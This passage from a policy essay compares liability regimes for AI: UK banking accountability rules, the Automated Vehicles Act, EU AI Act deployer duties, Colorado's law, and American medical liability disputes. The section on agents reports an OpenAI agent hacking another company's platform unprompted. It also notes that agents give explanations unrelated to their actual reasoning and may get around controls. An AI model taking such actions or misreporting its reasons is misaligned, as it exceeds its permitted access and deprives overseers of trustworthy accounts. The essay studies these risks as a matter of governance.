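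The FCA's 2019 review of banks found that senior managers generally understood what they were accountable for, but firms often couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. An employer could easily have the same problem with AI if it has a clear list of who is in charge but its staff don't know what careless use means in their jobs.

Penalties have been rare. Abarca's came seven years after the regime began and was the UK's first for breaching a conduct rule specific to senior managers, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. Regulators had fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but under a rule that also applies to other staff. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and Macfarlanes expected more fines within one to two years,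 but no wave of fines followed.

This is hard to interpret. Managers may be taking more care, which would leave less to punish. But regulators also have to prove what a reasonable manager would have done, sometimes years later and against a well-funded defense. The statements of responsibilities could be useful even without fines, since a manager who has signed for a task can't easily assume that a colleague is responsible for it. That seems likely to mean fewer forgotten tasks, although neither evaluation tested it.

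### A lighter regime from 2026

The government and both regulators want to halve the burden of the SM&CR while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) reports widespread support among those it consulted for streamlining the regime without losing its benefits. Most of the first changes took effect on April 24, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026).

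Some of the changes only reduce paperwork. For example, criminal record checks now stay valid for six months instead of three. Two other changes affect how well the written record matches what people do.

Firms now have up to six months to notify regulators of changes to the statements and maps of responsibilities, according to Chambers' *Financial services spotlight April SMCR reforms*. Firms used to have 12 weeks to get a temporary replacement approved. Now they only have to apply within that time, and the replacement can stay in the job until the regulator decides. The PRA decides all applications within three months, according to the FCA, so someone without approval could run part of a bank for nearly six months.

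These savings are sensible if the bank keeps its own records current. But an accurate record is most useful just after someone changes jobs, because that is when people tend to lose track of a task. A hospital that copied the British system should update its list the day an executive leaves, even if it reports the change later.

CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* explains that the second phase, which would make further cuts, requires amendments to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The government announced a bill in the King's Speech of May 13, 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*. The plans include what the FCA calls a "more proportionate replacement" for certification. This could matter more for AI than the changes for senior managers, because certification covers many of the people who advise customers and might act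 on an AI system's output.

### Moving driving offenses away from the driver

The banking rules hold a manager accountable as well as the firm, whereas the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes some liability away from an individual. The Act lets the government authorize a vehicle to drive itself on British roads if the vehicle can do so safely and legally. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares part of this process to a driving test for the vehicle.

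A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for how an authorized car drives. The person in the driving seat is the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offenses that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, have insurance, make sure children wear seat belts, and report accidents. The car can also signal the user-in-charge to take over, which the Act calls a *transition demand*. The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out.

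To be authorized, the car has to make this demand noticeable, leave enough time to respond, and deal safely with a user-in-charge who doesn't respond. In Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez had to watch the road the whole time and got almost no warning before the impact. Under the British rules, a user-in-charge doesn't have to monitor the road constantly and has a realistic chance to carry out the remaining duties. The rules therefore avoid the unachievable duty to take over instantaneously that Porter and colleagues described.

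The company faces mainly regulatory penalties, such as fines, orders to fix a problem, or the loss of its authorization. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving it false information, can be a crime. Under a separate law from 2018, an injured person can usually claim from the car's insurer without waiting for the company and the user-in-charge to settle who was driving. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

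A hospital can't simply copy this immunity, because the Act applies to a car that performs the whole driving task. A driver who only has help with steering or braking remains responsible, and the alert is closer to that kind of assistance. Before telling nurses that they needn't watch for deterioration, the hospital would need good evidence that the alert could detect it alone, and a dependable way to hand a patient back to them. The Act also has no track record yet. The government has been aiming to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

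### Oversight with training, authority and support

The European Union's AI Act addresses the deploying institution directly. Article 26 applies to *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Reed and colleagues identify five main duties:

- to use the system according to the developer's instructions;
- to assign competent people to oversee it;
- to ensure the quality of input data;
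- to monitor the system and keep its logs;
- to suspend its use if risks emerge.

The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that made nurses responsible for an alert but gave them no data on its errors, and no way to get it switched off, would have trouble meeting this standard. The duty also stays with the institution, which can't fulfill it by adding a sentence about "human oversight" to a nurse's job description.

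An institution must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty wouldn't oblige a hospital to retrain its alert if it began treating older patients, but together with the monitoring duty, it would give the hospital a strong reason to check whether the alert suited them.

Regulators can act on a breach before anyone is hurt. Fines for deployers can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. National law, not Article 26, still determines whether the nurse was negligent and how much an injured patient receives.

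The weakness is that much of the article concerns procedures. Reed and colleagues point out that an institution must guarantee that monitoring exists, but not that it prevents harm. They worry that detailed requirements turn compliance into ticking boxes. They regard the duty to suspend a system as absolute, but it begins only when the institution has reason to think there may be a risk. A hospital that monitored its alert badly might never have that reason, and a regulator would then have to show that the monitoring was inadequate.

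Employers also have longer to prepare. Article 26 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the hospital alert if its developer sold it as a medical device.

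### Relative fault in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. *AI state advocacy policy priorities*, a brief from the American Medical Association, says the earlier law focused on what developers had to disclose to deployers and deployers to users. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, to automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and health care. If such a decision unlawfully discriminates, a court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did.

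Dividing liability by relative fault is better than a fixed split, which can leave neither side with enough reason to act. Most of the loss could then fall on a developer that hid a known bias, or on a hospital that ignored a clear warning. But the court needs evidence of what each one knew and did, and without test results or records of warnings, it might have to guess.

The law does little to divide accountability between an employer and its staff. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants is the deployer, and the recruiter who reads the scores is normally just its employee. The distinction can disappear in a small medical practice because, as the AMA notes, physicians can be "developers, deployers, or end users". A doctor who buys an AI system for her own clinic may have the institution's duties as well as her own.

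### Doctors, hospitals and vendors in the United States

No American law settles the matter so directly for medicine, and the professional bodies disagree. *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors, adopted guidance on AI in spring 2024. Under the guidance, doctors remain responsible even if a hospital or another employer supplied the system. They have to explain their reasoning whether they follow or reject an AI recommendation, and they violate their professional duties if they fail to apply human judgment to "any output of AI."

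It's reasonable to ask a doctor why she prescribed a drug, but applying judgment to *any* output is a much larger task, and sometimes impossible. A doctor can't review an alert that never went off, or tell from one patient's risk score that a model has become less accurate.

The boards have power over doctors but not over hospitals or software companies, which may explain why their guidance concentrates on doctors. It discourages careless doctors from blaming the computer and keeps AI-assisted medicine within the boards' jurisdiction. States can adopt, change or ignore the guidance. Glenn Cohen, the Harvard law professor who, with Price, had argued for broader hospital liability, told Payne that the emphasis on doctors surprised him. He thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy AI or introduce it poorly.

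The AMA, the country's largest doctors' group, objected at once. Its president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, complained that the guidance would make doctors solely liable and argued that liability should be shared. He made a similar complaint about a new federal rule against discrimination by algorithms, but he overstated the problem, because that rule also applies to hospitals that receive federal money. The rule requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent discrimination, according to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*.

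In October 2026 the AMA published its own framework. It gives doctors, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctors, in the AMA's view, shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the system is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), which can make a customer cover the cost of a claim against the vendor.

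A policy that the AMA adopted in November asks for considerably more. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes its main demands:

- new federal and state laws should protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended;
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance;
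- hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors should be responsible if they require the use of a particular AI product and it causes a harmful error.

The last demand is the strongest, because an employer that forces a doctor to use a tool takes away her chance to refuse it. The first demand depends heavily on what "as intended" means. Suppose the instructions tell the doctor to review every recommendation, but she gets 200 a day and skims them. If skimming counts as intended use, the shield could protect careless doctors. If it doesn't, a vendor could remove the protection by writing instructions that nobody can follow.

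The shield could also leave a patient with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a legislature protected the doctor and a court still accepted that kind of clause, the patient's family could recover only from a hospital that was at fault or had required the software. A legislature could avoid this by protecting the doctor only when someone else is liable for the same injury, and enterprise liability would avoid it too.

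Each group's position would reduce its own burden or protect its own authority:

| Group | What it wants | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| State medical boards | Doctors answer for how they use AI | A clear standard for the people they can discipline |
| AMA | Developers and organizations answer for what doctors can't control | Fewer malpractice claims against doctors |
| Hospitals | Developers and vendors monitor the systems' performance | Less work, and less blame for missed errors |
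| Device makers | No extra monitoring after sale that ignores a product's actual risk | Lower costs and faster sales |

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally defend their position by saying that many systems are "black boxes," which makes flaws hard to find. That is a fair point about flaws inside the model, but a hospital can count the patients an alert missed without seeing inside it, and the vendor can't count them without the hospital's records. If hospitals leave the monitoring to vendors, and vendors do only what regulators require, the alert's misses could go uncounted at thousands of hospitals.

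A lawsuit won't necessarily settle who is accountable. Cohen told Medical Brief that the parties "may point to one another as the party at fault", and that their contracts may already have reallocated the liability. A patient who has never seen those contracts has to find out which party to sue.

### Agents that act before anyone can check

The medical boards' approach assumes that a doctor makes the final decision. An AI *agent* can act before there is a decision for her to make. Someone gives it a goal, and it chooses the steps, uses other software, and may use other AI systems to help. Reed and colleagues distinguish *goal autonomy*, which stays with the human, from *solution autonomy*, which the agent has. A clinic could ask an agent to clear a backlog of prescription renewals without knowing exactly how the agent would do it.

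Hospitals and AI laboratories are arguing about who should control AI agents and who should answer for them. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, the chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, called the dispute a "standoff" at a conference in New York. He said that in most states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals are particularly worried that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. That worry is plausible given a July 2026 *Times* report, cited by Reed and colleagues, that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself.

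Who controls an AI agent and who answers for the harm it causes should be decided together. A hospital chooses what to use an agent for and which records it can open. The laboratory that trains the underlying model knows more about how it tends to fail, but much less about the hospital's patients. If the laboratory can change the model without the hospital's agreement, the hospital may have to answer for behavior it never tested. If the laboratory had to pay for every injury, it would be paying for some reckless uses it had no chance to prevent.

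Reed and colleagues think it isn't enough to treat the agent like an employee, whose mistakes the hospital already has to pay for, because an agent is less predictable than a person and can't reliably explain itself. A supervisor can ask a nurse why she delayed calling a doctor and check her answer against the notes and what colleagues saw. An agent will also give a plausible reason, but that reason may have little to do with what produced the action. Regulators may also learn little from one failure about what the agent will do next time, so they find it harder to turn a mistake into advice for everyone else.

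Britain's banking rules face the same difficulty. The Mills Review, a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, warned that the regulator might be unable to identify a person responsible for what an AI decides. Reed and colleagues report that the review left the question to future reform of liability rules. They argue that responsibility for a tool or a human agent usually depends on which risks were foreseeable, but an AI agent may do something that no manager foresaw.

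A manager may not be able to predict which strange thing an agent will do, but he can predict that it will sometimes do strange things, and by Thompson's standard that is enough to rule out ignorance as an excuse. Reasonable steps could include limiting the records an agent can open, requiring approval before it does anything irreversible, and making sure someone can stop it. If a manager had done all this and the agent still got around the controls, the case for holding the laboratory accountable would be much stronger.

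The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minority groups as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense because choosing to use such a system and act on its output carries responsibility.

But finding an institution responsible doesn't ensure that it looks for problems. Regulation can reward it for not looking, as Pennsylvania's knowledge requirement for hospitals can. Reed and colleagues warn that institutions will prefer not to know about harm if monitoring reveals it too late to prevent it. A rule for agents therefore needs to penalize missing records as well as bad outcomes.

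Reed and colleagues propose keeping the institution primarily responsible while bringing developers and other suppliers within regulators' reach. Microsoft, which sells AI to such institutions, helped fund their work, although the proposal would put more duties on companies like it. Britain may soon try a version of the idea in finance, where Reed and colleagues expect it to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Those providers would then have some governance duties, and a bank's senior manager could rely on more than a contract when asking a supplier for evidence.

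The American Medical Association (AMA) has also begun to set conditions. Its framework for AI agents requires evidence before AI is given clinical authority, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. This is sensible, and similar to what Britain requires of self-driving cars. It would also serve the interests of the AMA's members by slowing the transfer of doctors' work to machines.

Utah may offer an early test. Doctronic, a company trying out AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner's audience that the state was considering shared liability. Insurance would help an injured patient get paid and give the insurer a reason to ask how often renewals go wrong, but it wouldn't establish who is responsible for switching the system off when they do.
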